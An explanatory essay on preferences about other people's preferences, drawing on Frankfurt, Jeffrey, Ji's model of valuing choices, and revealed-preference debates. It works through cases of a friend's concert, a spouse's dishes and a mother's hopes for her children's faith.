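# Preferences about other people's preferences, and what counts as holding a preference

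## What it is to have a preference about someone else's preference

A preference about someone else's preference is a wish that someone else want one thing more than another. A mother may hope that her son will come to like reading. A man may want his wife to want children, and would take little comfort if she merely agreed to have them. People with such wishes usually also have wishes about what the other person does and how well her life goes, but those are separate wishes. Philosophers have written a good deal about the related wish to have different wants oneself, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

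The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so it differs from the claim that X is better. It is comparative because it always compares two items, whereas "good" and "desired" can apply to just one. Everyday talk of wanting fits this pattern once the unstated alternative is added. For example, "Ines wants to go to the concert" means that she prefers going to not going.

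A utility function represents such a ranking with numbers. It gives every option a number u, such that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If Ines ranks a concert above an evening at home, and the evening at home above an office party, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. The usual way to measure how much she prefers one option to another, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, relies on gambles. It assigns 1 to the concert and 0 to the party, then finds the gamble between them that Ines thinks exactly as good as a guaranteed evening at home. If that gamble gives her a 70 per cent chance of the concert, home has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the step from party to home is more than twice the step from home to concert. These numbers encode only her preferences, although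 an older tradition in economics used "utility" to mean pleasure.

A ranking can have a utility function of this sort only if it is transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent). People's rankings are often incomplete. Ines, for example, may never have compared the concert with an evening at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these gaps would close in exactly one way if the person thought about it, some could close in several ways, and some would never close. So when a friend hopes that Ines wants to go, there may not yet be a fact about whether she does.

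### Wanting to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described desires about one's own desires. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order desire. His best-known example, as lecture notes from Pomona College retell it, is a pair of drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants not to crave the drug, but the craving is stronger and he takes it. Frankfurt thinks this man can sensibly claim that the force moving him is not his own. The other addict has the same craving but no view about whether he should have it. Frankfurt calls someone like this a "wanton".

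Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants only to have a desire, while the unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to determine what he does. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" only for the addict's kind of desire, and he argues that these volitions are what make a creature a person.

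Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on the logic of decision, turned the idea into a ranking in *Preference among Preferences*, an article in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Take a smoker, and write S for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain". His first-order preference is

S pref A.

That whole expression is itself a sentence, true or false of the smoker, so it can stand on either side of another "pref". If he would rather be someone who preferred to abstain, then it is also the case that

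(A pref S) pref (S pref A).

The two lines are consistent because the first ranks two ways of acting and the second ranks two states of his own mind. The second is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about preferences.

In this notation, the two preferences can belong to different people. Tomas can prefer that Ines prefer going out to staying in, rather than the reverse, which is an other-directed preference. In a footnote to *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, the economist Jun Hyun Ji (2025) extends the idea from people who wish they liked exercise to parents who wish their child preferred homework to television, and to people who want a partner to prefer marriage. The grammar changes a little in the other-directed case. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, distinguishes preferring *to do* one thing rather than another from preferring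 *that* one thing be so rather than another. Tomas can prefer to go to a concert, but he can only prefer that Ines want to go, because her wanting to go isn't something he can simply choose to do.

Two parts of Frankfurt's account do not apply to preferences about someone else's desires. First, he says a person has free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. If Ines's desires are the ones Tomas wants her to have, that does not make anyone free in this sense, because the wish about her desires is his. Second, the addict feels his own craving, whereas Tomas has to work out what Ines wants from what she does, what she tells him and how she seems.

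### A friend and a concert

Suppose Tomas plays the viola in an amateur quartet that performs on Friday, and he has hopes about his friend Ines. He could be hoping for at least four things.

Suppose a man is giving a concert and a woman he knows might attend. He might want her to go just because the hall is large and the audience small, in which case a stranger would do as well. He might want her to get whatever she wants, even if that is a quiet evening elsewhere. He might want her to want to go. Or he might want her to want to go for a particular reason, such as the music, and would be rather mortified to learn that she was only being loyal.

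| What happens on Friday | She goes | She gets what she wants | She wants to go | She wants to go for the music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer sends her; she would rather be at home | yes | no | no | no |
| She wants an evening at home and has one | no | yes | no | no |
| She wants to go out of loyalty to Tomas, but her train breaks down | no | no | yes | no |
| She wants to go for the music, but her train breaks down | no | no | yes | yes |

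Each of the first three wishes can come true while all the others fail. The fourth can come true while the first two fail, but not without the third, since nobody can want to go for the music without wanting to go.

Only the last two columns contain preferences about a preference in the strict sense. The first concerns an act. The second mentions Ines's preferences but takes them as they are, so if she had wanted the opposite, Tomas would have wanted the opposite for her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's term "external preference" likewise refers to a preference about the goods and opportunities that others get, not about what they want. A forum post, *Taking into account another's preferences*, writes the second wish as U′ = U + aV, where U is one's own utility function, V is the other person's and a is a weight. If the other person does the same in return, each function contains the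 other, and economists call such utilities interdependent. "Recursive utility" would also describe this loop, but in economics that name normally refers to a model of how one person values her own present and future. In the post's formula, Tomas gains when V is high. The third wish is about which function V is, and adding more of V to U cannot express that.

People often confuse these wishes. Elo (2016), in *Preference over preference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists everyday preferences about other people's preferences, including that friends enjoy exercise, that people like one's clothes, and that people nearby not smoke. The wishes about exercise and clothes belong in the third column. The wish about smoking, as worded, belongs in the first, because someone who dislikes breathing smoke needs the people around her not to smoke, whether or not they want to. Elo also points out that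 one can satisfy a wish like the one about clothes in three ways, by finding out what people like and wearing that, by looking for people who already like what one wears, or by changing the taste of the people one already knows. Similarly, Tomas could put something on the programme that Ines already loves, invite a friend who likes quartets, or try to teach Ines to like them, and only the last of these involves changing anyone's preferences.

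It also matters whether Tomas wants the third thing for its own sake. Philosophers call a desire instrumental if a person wants something only as a means to something else, and intrinsic if they want it at least partly for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) observes that second-order desires are often instrumental, and gives the example of someone who wants not to act on an urge to yell at a drunk in the street, mainly because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window. Similarly, Tomas may want Ines to want to go merely because people who want to go tend to turn up. In that case, a guarantee that she will come anyway should fully satisfy him. If it doesn't, her wanting to go mattered to him in itself. The same distinction applies to Ines's desire. When Tomas hopes that she wants to go for the music, he hopes that her desire is not just a means to pleasing him.

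A case like that of Frankfurt's doctor can also arise between two people. Ines has an exam on Saturday. Tomas could want her to feel some desire to go to the concert while still thinking she ought to stay in and revise, or he could want that desire to win. That is, he could want her to prefer the concert in one respect, as entertainment, or to prefer it all things considered. "I want her to want to come" could naturally express either. If Ines stays at her desk, wishing she were at the concert, the first desire is satisfied but the second is not.

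### What would make it true that she wants to go

The discussion so far assumes that there is a plain fact about whether Ines wants to go. People have long disagreed about what that fact consists in. Mulligan lists some candidates: a mental state, a disposition, an episode, a theoretical construct or something purely behavioural. Four tests cover most of what people appeal to in practice when deciding whether someone has a preference.

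On a behavioural account, Ines wants to go if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her there. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. A preference that an observer infers from choices is called a "revealed" preference.

On one account, a person wants to go somewhere if she says she does, or would say so if asked. A preference that a person reports is called a "stated" preference.

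On an account based on feelings, a person wants to go to an event if she tends to feel pleased at the prospect of being there and displeased at the prospect of missing it.

On a coherence view, she wants to go if what she does, says and feels fit together well enough for an observer to make sense of her as wanting to. Philosophers call such theories holistic because no single sign is decisive.

Other theories tie desire to judging a thing good, to where a person's attention goes, or to a certain kind of learning in the brain, but the four above are enough to show the difficulty.

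Suppose that Ines buys a concert ticket on Monday and tells Tomas she wouldn't miss it. By Friday she is dreading the evening, and she is relieved to hear that the concert is off because the second violinist has flu. Tomas got his third wish according to the behaviour test, since Ines took every step needed to attend, and according to the claims test, since she said she wouldn't miss it. He did not get it according to the feelings test, because she dreaded going. He probably did not get it according to the coherence test either, but it is hard to be sure, because holistic theories seldom specify how much has to fit, which leaves his wish equally vague.

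More information about Ines would not help Tomas. He could know about the ticket, the promise, the dread and the relief, and still not know whether he had got what he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler case, in which a woman called Nora desires tea. She might want to own a cup of tea or to drink one, soon or someday, and until it is clear which of these would satisfy her, it is not clear what she desires. Nora's desire can be made definite by saying more about the tea and when she is to have it, but Tomas's desire is for a state of wanting, so making it definite requires saying what wanting is. The question about wishes for other people's wants therefore cannot be answered without also addressing what it is to want something.

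Tomas can settle the matter himself by saying he meant that Ines should look forward to the quartet. He then has a definite wish about her feelings and needs no general theory. Ji more or less does the same in building a formal model, where to prefer a preference means to prefer *behaving as if* one had it, and wishing that somebody had certain desires inside counts as something else. In the later version, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji 2026), an evaluator values a choice partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that the person preferred the chosen option to everything else available. Ines reveals more about her preference for the quartet by giving up a party for it than by turning up on an empty evening, but her dread plays no part in the model.

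A modeller can stipulate what counts as a preference. A person who tells a friend "I want you to want to come" usually hasn't specified this, so the friend has to guess which of several things would satisfy the request. The definition also affects how Tomas could get Ines to want to go. If behaviour counts, promising her a good dinner afterwards might be enough; if feelings count, he may have to find her a quartet she likes.

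## Wanting a spouse to want to do the dishes

Ji begins the 2026 paper with an exchange between a husband and his wife, who is upset about the undone dishes. He asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, and she replies, "Because you should want to do it."

In a footnote to the 2025 draft, where the wife is named Amy, Ji separates three things that could be upsetting her. Amy might mind that the plates are dirty, that her husband chose to leave them dirty, or that he dislikes washing up. His dislike could upset her even on an evening when he does it willingly. If only the plates bother her, telling him to do them is a good solution. Ji's model covers the complaint about what he chose, but not the one about what he dislikes.

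### Why she can't just ask

One problem with asking a husband to do the dishes is that his doing them is then weaker evidence of what he prefers. Suppose Amy thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her husband, Bob, prefers a clean kitchen to an extra half hour of television. Without being asked, he would wash up on 80 evenings in 100 if he prefers the clean kitchen, and on 10 if he prefers television. If Amy finds him washing up unprompted, the probability that he prefers the clean kitchen rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. If she asks him, he will probably wash up whichever he prefers, say on 100 evenings in 100 if it's the clean kitchen and on 90 if it's television. Finding him washing up then raises the probability only to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.45), or 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the more likely Bob is to comply when he would rather watch television, the less Amy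 learns from his compliance.

Asking can also change why Bob does the dishes. He might have got up because the pans were dirty or because it was his turn, but now he gets up because Amy asked. If she wanted him to do them because the pans were dirty, her request has replaced that reason, and even knowing everything about his mind wouldn't give her what she wanted.

These two troubles would differ if Amy later saw a message Bob had sent his brother a minute before she spoke, saying he was off to do the dishes. If she only lacked evidence, she would now have it, and asking would have done no harm. If she cared about his reason, the message wouldn't settle the matter, because he may have gone to the sink as planned or to keep the peace. She could also get evidence by saying nothing for a week and watching, but if she cares about his reasons, she would do better to get him to see what is so unpleasant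 about a dirty kitchen.

Her reply in Ji's exchange has the same difficulty. Once she has told Bob that he should want to do the dishes, he has a motive to act as though he wants to. Even if he washes them unprompted next week, that is weaker evidence that he wants to than if she had said nothing.

### How Ji values a choice

In the model, Bob picks an option from a menu and Amy judges his choice. Amy and Bob can be the same person. Amy ranks pairs (x, A), where A is the menu and x is the option Bob picked. Each pair represents Bob preferring x to everything else in A.

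Two assumptions reduce Bob's whole preference ordering to a pair of this kind. The first is that Amy doesn't care how he ranks the options he passed over. The second is that she considers his indifference between two options no worse than a preference for the one she favours. The second assumption is rather strong, since many people take indifference as a lack of interest, and Ji discusses dropping it in an extension.

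Amy also has an ideal ranking for Bob, the one she thinks he ought to have. A function v represents this ranking, which stays the same whatever the menu. If v(dishes) = 10 and v(television) = 0, she would like him to prefer the dishes. Ji adds the standard conditions of expected-utility theory, so the sizes of the gaps between values of v matter as well as their order.

The main axiom is Relativity. For any two menus A and B, there is some x in A and some y in B such that Amy ranks (x, A) and (y, B) equally. (Menus include coin flips between their options, so an exact tie is always possible.) The axiom reflects the idea that a person can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. Ji gives the example of an investor who wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The first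 is the better partner, even though he ended up with less money. If Relativity failed, Amy would prefer every possible choice from one menu to every possible choice from another, and she would simply want Bob to have the things on the better menu, whatever he preferred.

It follows that all choices from one-option menus are equally good. Ji calls them vacuous, since a man who can only wash up shows nothing about himself by washing up. Together the axioms give this value for a choice:

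V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here the benchmark r(A) is an option or coin flip on the menu that Amy values exactly as much as Bob having no choice. Ji interprets a positive V as pride and a negative V as disappointment or guilt.

So far Amy doesn't care about the plates. To bring them back, Ji modifies Relativity, so that each menu has a benchmark that is worth as much when Bob picks it freely as when he simply gets it. The value of a choice is then

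U(x, A) = u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A)),

where u(x) is what the outcome is worth to Amy however it came about.

Suppose clean dishes are worth 6 to her and dirty ones 0, and that her benchmark is halfway between the highest and lowest values of v on the menu. With dishes and television available, the benchmark is 5. Now suppose Bob could also unblock the outside drain, a nastier chore that is worth nothing extra to her that evening. She has no view about which of the two chores Bob should prefer, so v(drain) is also 10.

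| What Bob does | Outcome, u | What the choice reveals, V | Total, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washes up when he could have watched television | 6 | +5 | 11 |
| Washes up when the only alternative was the drain | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Washes up because he has no alternative | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Watches television because the water is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches television when he could have washed up | 0 | −5 | −5 |

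The plates are equally clean in the top three rows and equally dirty in the other two. Bob gets no credit for choosing the dishes over the drain, because that choice shows only that he dislikes the drain more.

Ji classifies Amy's attitude by where she sets her benchmark, and calls it purely paternalistic if the benchmark is the best option on the menu. V is then 0 when Bob chooses the dishes over television and −10 when he doesn't, so the best he can do is avoid disappointing her. Such a wife would have no reason to avoid ordering him to do the dishes, since they are worth 6 to her whether he does them under orders or by choice. The wife in the exchange therefore can't be purely paternalistic. At the other extreme, which Ji calls pure libertarianism, the benchmark is the worst option, so V is 10 when Bob chooses the dishes and 0 when he chooses television.

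In Ji's preferred version, the benchmark depends on what Amy expects Bob to want. It equals the highest value of v + e on the menu minus the highest value of e, where e is the preference she expects him to have. If e is 6 for television and 0 for the dishes, the benchmark is 10 − 6 = 4, and washing up earns Bob 6. On the night of a cup final, with e at 12 for television, the benchmark falls to 12 − 12 = 0, so washing up earns him 10 and watching the match loses him nothing.

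This version also explains what a request does. After Amy asks, Bob can watch television only by refusing his wife, and she might expect that option to appeal to him at −3. The dishes are now the obvious choice, so the benchmark rises to 10 − 0 = 10 and washing up earns nothing. The model therefore captures the loss of evidence quite well, but it can't capture the change of reason, because the pair is (dishes, {dishes, television}) whether Bob gives up television out of affection or to win an argument.

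The formula has a more awkward consequence when Amy expects Bob to enjoy washing up, with e at 3 for the dishes and 0 for television. The benchmark is 13 − 3 = 10, and Bob again earns nothing, because all the credit goes to a man who resists temptation. But a wife who says "you should want to" would presumably be delighted with a husband who enjoys washing up, and it isn't obvious that she wants one who has to tear himself away from the football. The formula measures pride in a hard choice, which seems to be different from satisfaction at a good preference.

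For the same reason, adding a better option can leave someone worse off. Ji's example is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides money and the other has no say. This dictator expects himself to be selfish but thinks he ought to be generous. He can pick 5 each, or 6 for himself and 4 for the other player, and if he picks 5 each, his choice has a V of 1. Now add a third option of 7 each. Both players get more, so he takes it, but V drops to 0 because he gave up neither money nor generosity. If his pride is worth more to him than the extra money, he is better off without the third option. A small television in the kitchen might have the same effect on Bob and Amy, since Bob could watch it while doing the dishes and Amy would never find out which he preferred.

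### Whether washing up shows that he wants to

All this relies on Bob's choices revealing his preferences. That assumption faces general objections, and some particular ones apply to husbands.

In *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice*, Sela, Berger and Kim (2017) argue that a choice seems to reveal less about preference when it takes self-control, because self-control often overrides a person's desires in favour of norms, outside constraints or long-term aims. They studied how people infer their own preferences from their choices, so the result applies to Amy only by analogy. If it does apply, it is in tension with Ji's benchmark. The harder it is for Bob to leave the match, the prouder of him Amy should be, but the less reason she has to think he wanted to leave.

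Bob may also do the dishes because he has no good excuse to avoid them. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) gives an example of a person who likes a selfish option, a, better than either of two donations, b and d, which carry different risks. He can choose a over b and pass it off as a taste for risk, or choose a over d and pass it off as caution. When all three are available, neither excuse works, because a risk-lover would pick d and a cautious person would pick b. He may then donate to avoid looking selfish, so his donation doesn't show that he prefers donating.

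Ji proposes an experiment that avoids some of this. A person who cares only about money will be the passive player in a dictator game, and must pick the dictator from several candidates after seeing how they divided money between themselves and other people. She should rank a candidate who chose an equal split over a selfish one first and a candidate who did the reverse last, with candidates who had only one option tied in between. Her wish for money thus gives her a preference about someone else's preferences, which an experimenter can observe. Ji thinks dating, recruitment, trials and elections are somewhat like this.

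The inference works only if the candidates have stable tastes, make no mistakes and don't know that anyone will judge them by their choices. Bob certainly knows that Amy will judge him by his. The person picking a dictator values a candidate's preferences only for the money they will bring her, whereas Amy may care about Bob's preferences for their own sake.

### The same offer with different alternatives

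Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that people judge a choice partly by what the chooser passed over. In this game, a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

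The proposer had ten points to split and could choose between only two offers. One always gave the proposer 8 points and the responder 2. The other varied from game to game.

| What the proposer could have offered instead (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 again, so no real choice | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

In all four games, a responder who rejects 8/2 loses 2 points and the proposer loses 8. Someone who cared only about money, or only about how equal the final payoffs were, would respond to 8/2 the same way in each. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on the distribution of payoffs can't fully explain this kind of retaliation.

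The figures fit Ji's formula fairly well. When the proposer has no real choice, his offer is no evidence of what he wants, so the 18 per cent who reject it are presumably reacting to the outcome alone. Responders reject the same offer more often when he passed over 5/5, and less often when he passed over 10/0. The 2/8 row hints at the responders' ideal ranking. If they thought proposers should want responders to have as much as possible, they would mind passing over 2/8 the most, since it leaves them 6 points worse off, but they minded it less than passing over 5/5. Most of them seem to expect a proposer to want equal shares, but not to want to be poorer than they are.

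It is less clear that responders care about the proposer's preferences as such. They could be punishing an unkind intention, or blaming him for an act he could have avoided. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) stated their view in the title of their paper, *Testing theories of fairness: Intentions matter*. Some later models of reciprocity combine a term for how unequal an offer was with another for how deliberate it was.

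Preference, intention and blame vary together in these four games, so the rejection rates can't separate them. A different game might, if the proposer had no alternative to 8/2 but the responder learned that he would have picked it anyway. If responders care about what he wants, they should reject this offer more often than the usual 18 per cent. If they care about what he did to them, the rate shouldn't change, because he had no choice.

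Amy's complaint also goes further than anything in this experiment. A responder who gets half the money has nothing to retaliate against, even if the proposer gave it reluctantly. Amy's husband could wash the dishes voluntarily because he thought it was the decent thing to do, and she could still feel that something was missing.

### Wanting him to be moved by her

What is missing might have more to do with Amy than with the dishes. According to an account of second-personal desire published in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association in 2017, we want the other person to be moved by our desire. Bob's ranking of dishes over television wouldn't be enough to satisfy that wish, because he could have the ranking for reasons unrelated to Amy.

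Suppose Amy goes away for a week. One version of Bob keeps the kitchen spotless because he can't stand a dirty sink. Another lets the plates pile up, then washes them all on the evening she returns because he knows she hates coming home to a mess. Ji's formula favours the first Bob because he chose the dishes over television every night. But if Amy wants her desire to move him, she should prefer the second, who at least did the dishes for her sake.

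This also changes what is wrong with asking. If Amy wants Bob to act for the sake of the pans, a request gives him the wrong reason. If she wants him to act because she wants him to, he learns from a request exactly what should move him, so it's puzzling that she objects. The most likely explanation is that a request from a spouse also raises the prospect of a row, and Bob may be responding to that. She might then be content to say "I hate waking up to dirty dishes" and leave the rest to him, provided he doesn't hear it as an order. Her reply in the exchange, "you should want to", fits either wish, since it doesn't specify whether he should want to for the sake of the pans or for her sake.

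### Ranking all of someone's preferences

Amy may care about more than one choice on one evening. Bob has an ordering of all the things he might do, and she could like some orderings better than others. Economists call a ranking of orderings a hyperpreference. Asking people for theirs quickly becomes impractical as options are added, because three options have 6 strict orderings and twelve have 479,001,600.

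In *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025) instead infer a person's hyperpreference from that person's own ranking of the options. In one of their examples, a manager ranks three job candidates a, b, c, from best to worst. A colleague who will have to work with the winner would have ranked them b, c, a. Would the colleague have minded less if the manager had ranked them b, a, c?

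The colleague and the manager agree that b is better than c, but they disagree about a and b and about a and c. If the manager's order were b, a, c, they would disagree only about a and c. Under the axiom of disagreement aversion, an ordering is better than another if it disagrees with one's own on only some of the pairs on which the other does. So the colleague would have minded b, a, c less. One can work this out by comparing pairs, without knowing how strongly she feels about anybody.

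Two more axioms complete the theory. Under independence, a disagreement about a pair counts the same however the orderings rank other pairs. Under symmetry, if a person is indifferent between two options or has never compared them, she doesn't care which one someone else ranks higher. Together the axioms yield rules that weight each disagreement and add up the weights. If every weight is 1, the total is the Kendall tau distance, a standard count of the pairs on which two rankings differ. The weights can also vary, so that being indifferent about a pair counts differently from being unable to compare it.

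The weights matter when two rankings each disagree with the desired one on a pair where the other doesn't. Suppose Amy would like Bob to rank the dishes first, the laundry second and television last. Bob might instead rank them laundry, dishes, television, or dishes, television, laundry. Each ranking differs from the one Amy wants on exactly one pair, so they tie on the simple count, but most people would expect her to prefer the first because it puts both chores ahead of television.

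Ji also scores whole orderings, by adding up v for the option Bob would take from each possible pair. With v at 10 for the dishes, 8 for the laundry and 0 for television, the scores are as follows.

| Bob's ordering, best first | Pairs on which he differs from Amy's ideal | Ji's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes, laundry, television | 0 | 28 |
| Laundry, dishes, television | 1 | 26 |
| Dishes, television, laundry | 1 | 20 |
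| Laundry, television, dishes | 2 | 16 |
| Television, dishes, laundry | 2 | 10 |
| Television, laundry, dishes | 3 | 8 |

Each disagreement lowers Ji's score by the gap in v between the two options, which is 2 between dishes and laundry and 8 between laundry and television. For strict orderings, the score amounts to a weighted count of disagreements, with the gaps as weights.

The important difference is where Amy's ideal for Bob comes from. Ji lets her have any ideal. Nana Noumi and colleagues derive it from her own preferences, assuming that people want others' orderings to be close to theirs. That assumption makes sense for a colleague who has to live with the manager's decision. It fails if Amy would much rather watch television than wash up, because it then implies that she wants Bob to feel the same. Redescribing the options as "Bob washes up", "Amy washes up" and "nobody washes up"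 fixes this, because she can rank them in that order and hope that he does too. But it doesn't help when two people want something that only one of them can have. Someone who wants the last slice of cake hopes that the other person doesn't want it, and the further apart their preferences are, the better.

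## Wanting a child to share one's faith

Helen has gone to the same parish church all her life, and she hopes that her four grown children want a religious life too, not just that they lead one. Her son Simon goes to church every Sunday, but the services don't move him, and he says so if anyone asks. Kate tells people that her faith matters more to her than anything, but she hasn't been to a service in six years and feels indifferent about whether she goes. Peter calls himself an atheist and never goes, but when he walks past the church during evensong he longs to go in, and he feels low for an hour afterwards. Ruth goes to church and loves it, and she tells people so.

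The four tests give these answers to the question of whether each of them wants a religious life.

| | Behaviour | Claims | Feelings | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Kate | no | yes | no | unclear |
| Peter | no | no | yes | unclear |
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Helen seems to have got her wish with Ruth. Whether she got it with the others depends on which test is right. She might be happier about Peter, who never goes to church, than about Simon, who goes every Sunday, which would suggest that she cares most about what her children feel. But another parent would be happier about Simon, and neither parent's reaction shows what counts as wanting something.

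### What Simon shows by going

A behavioural test is attractive mainly because anybody can count how often Simon goes to church. Samuelson wanted the same advantage for economics. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), economists defined preferences by choices mainly because most of them thought nobody could measure utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that restrictions on choices alone could yield everything the existing theory implied about consumer demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, which helped give economists good methods for calculating the utility they had set out to eliminate.

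Beck distinguishes this research programme from two philosophical claims: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. Under the first claim, Helen has to guess from Simon's attendance whether he wants a religious life. Under the second, his attendance settles that he does, because the preference is just the pattern in his choices.

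The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a radical version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. According to the summary in Dietrich and List (2016), *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, they hold that two economic theories are equivalent if they imply the same choices. So the theory that Simon loves God and the theory that he dreads his mother's disapproval would be the same theory in different words, as long as both implied the same choices.

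The usual objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2024) illustrates this with two men, Vincent and Tony, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it's closed. Similarly, Kate may stay away from church because she thinks the diocese shut it down. Belief matters even more in religious acts than in choosing a restaurant. Two people taking communion make the same movements, even if one believes he is receiving the body of Christ and the other believes it is only a wafer and eats it to please his mother.

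Hausman also objects that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers that one candidate win, although the result isn't up to her. Similarly, Helen can't choose what Kate wants, so if people only had preferences between options they could choose, Helen would have no preference about Kate's preferences.

A behaviourist could reply that Helen would choose this if she could, for example by pressing a button that made Kate want a religious life. Hausman answers this kind of reply by saying that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice, and that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was on offer is already a state of mind. The button test also gives the wrong result for some parents. Helen might care whether Kate comes to faith but refuse to press the button because she wants Kate to get there by herself.

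Preferences are also supposed to explain choices. If Simon's preference for church is just the pattern of his going, then "he goes because he wants to" means only that he goes because he goes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we can explain many facts by bringing them under a single pattern, without citing a cause. That might satisfy an economist with data on ten thousand shoppers, but Helen already knows the pattern of Simon's churchgoing and would like to know what causes it.

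### Describing his options better

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that behaviourists can't ignore beliefs, but argues that they need them only to describe a person's options. Since Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, he isn't choosing between two pizzerias, and where he eats doesn't show which he prefers. As Beck sets out the proposal, the options have to be described in a way that is consistent with what the person believes. The description also has to include every feature for which his choice would depend on whether he believed it was present.

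This is a much better test of Simon. Suppose he would stay in bed if he believed that Helen would never find out. Then the description of his options should include whether she finds out. His choices show that he prefers going to church if she will find out and staying in bed if she won't. This gives Helen a good idea of why he goes, without anyone having to ask him how he feels about God.

Beck doubts that Thoma has avoided talking about motives. Simon also believes that the church has a slate roof, but nobody would include the roof in a description of his options. The obvious reason is that he cares whether his mother finds out and doesn't care about the roof. If so, the behaviourist is using information about what he wants without calling it that. Thoma could correctly reply that one discovers which features matter by changing them and watching what he does, but Simon has thousands of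 beliefs about the church, and anyone deciding which to test first would start from some idea of what he cares about. Hausman objects instead that once beliefs are part of the options, one can't observe what a person has chosen just by watching him.

Thoma defends a technical use of the word "preference", and Helen's use isn't technical. Beck points out that a behaviourist economist can consistently tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference, but Helen needs some idea of what she is asking about Simon.

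Hausman's definition of a preference helps explain why Helen might be disappointed. He takes a preference in economics to be a total evaluation, which ranks options by everything that influences a person's choice except beliefs and constraints. A partial evaluation covers only one respect, as when Ines prefers the concert as entertainment. Simon's total evaluation puts church above bed because it includes his affection for his mother and his sense of duty. Helen wants him to rank church above bed even without considering her, which is a partial evaluation. This fits Thoma's view in *Reply to Hausman* (2024) that the best explanations often cite partial evaluations of particular aspects of the options.

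### Why choices aren't enough

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states of mind. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, Helen's hope is about Simon's faith, though his attendance may be the best evidence she has of it.

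Dietrich and List's positive argument is that the best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of a preference. Scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists accept electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Economists should therefore accept that preferences exist. This is a good reply to the view that preferences are only a convenient way of summarising choices. It helps Helen less, because Dietrich and List count a state as a preference if it motivates action, and they leave aside what it feels like to have it. Whatever motivates Simon to get up on Sundays could be a real mental state and still not be what she hoped for.

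Dietrich and List also discuss a dinner guest invented by Amartya Sen. When the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, may want the host's approval, or may have a complicated preference about apples in company, and all of these could produce the same choices. Dietrich and List think one explanation can still be correct and the others wrong, and that economists should look for other evidence to find out which. The simplest such evidence is what the guest says when asked. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further than Dietrich and List and argues that even standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

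### Taking Kate at her word

Helen asks Kate whether she wants a religious life, and Kate says yes. People are usually the final authority on what they want. If a customer orders coffee, a waiter can't justify bringing tea by saying that she really wanted tea. One reason is that people have evidence about themselves that others lack, and Kate knows better than Helen what goes through her mind on a Sunday morning. Another is that when Kate says "I want to serve God," she is partly committing herself, which nobody else can do for her.

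Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can be sincere and still wrong about their own choices. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people photographs of two faces at a time and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

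Kate could likewise give a fluent and honest explanation of a devotion she doesn't have. The experiment doesn't make this likely, because a slight preference between two strangers' faces is easy to lose track of, whereas Kate has had years to notice what her faith means to her. But the experiment does show that her ability to explain her devotion is fairly weak evidence that she has it.

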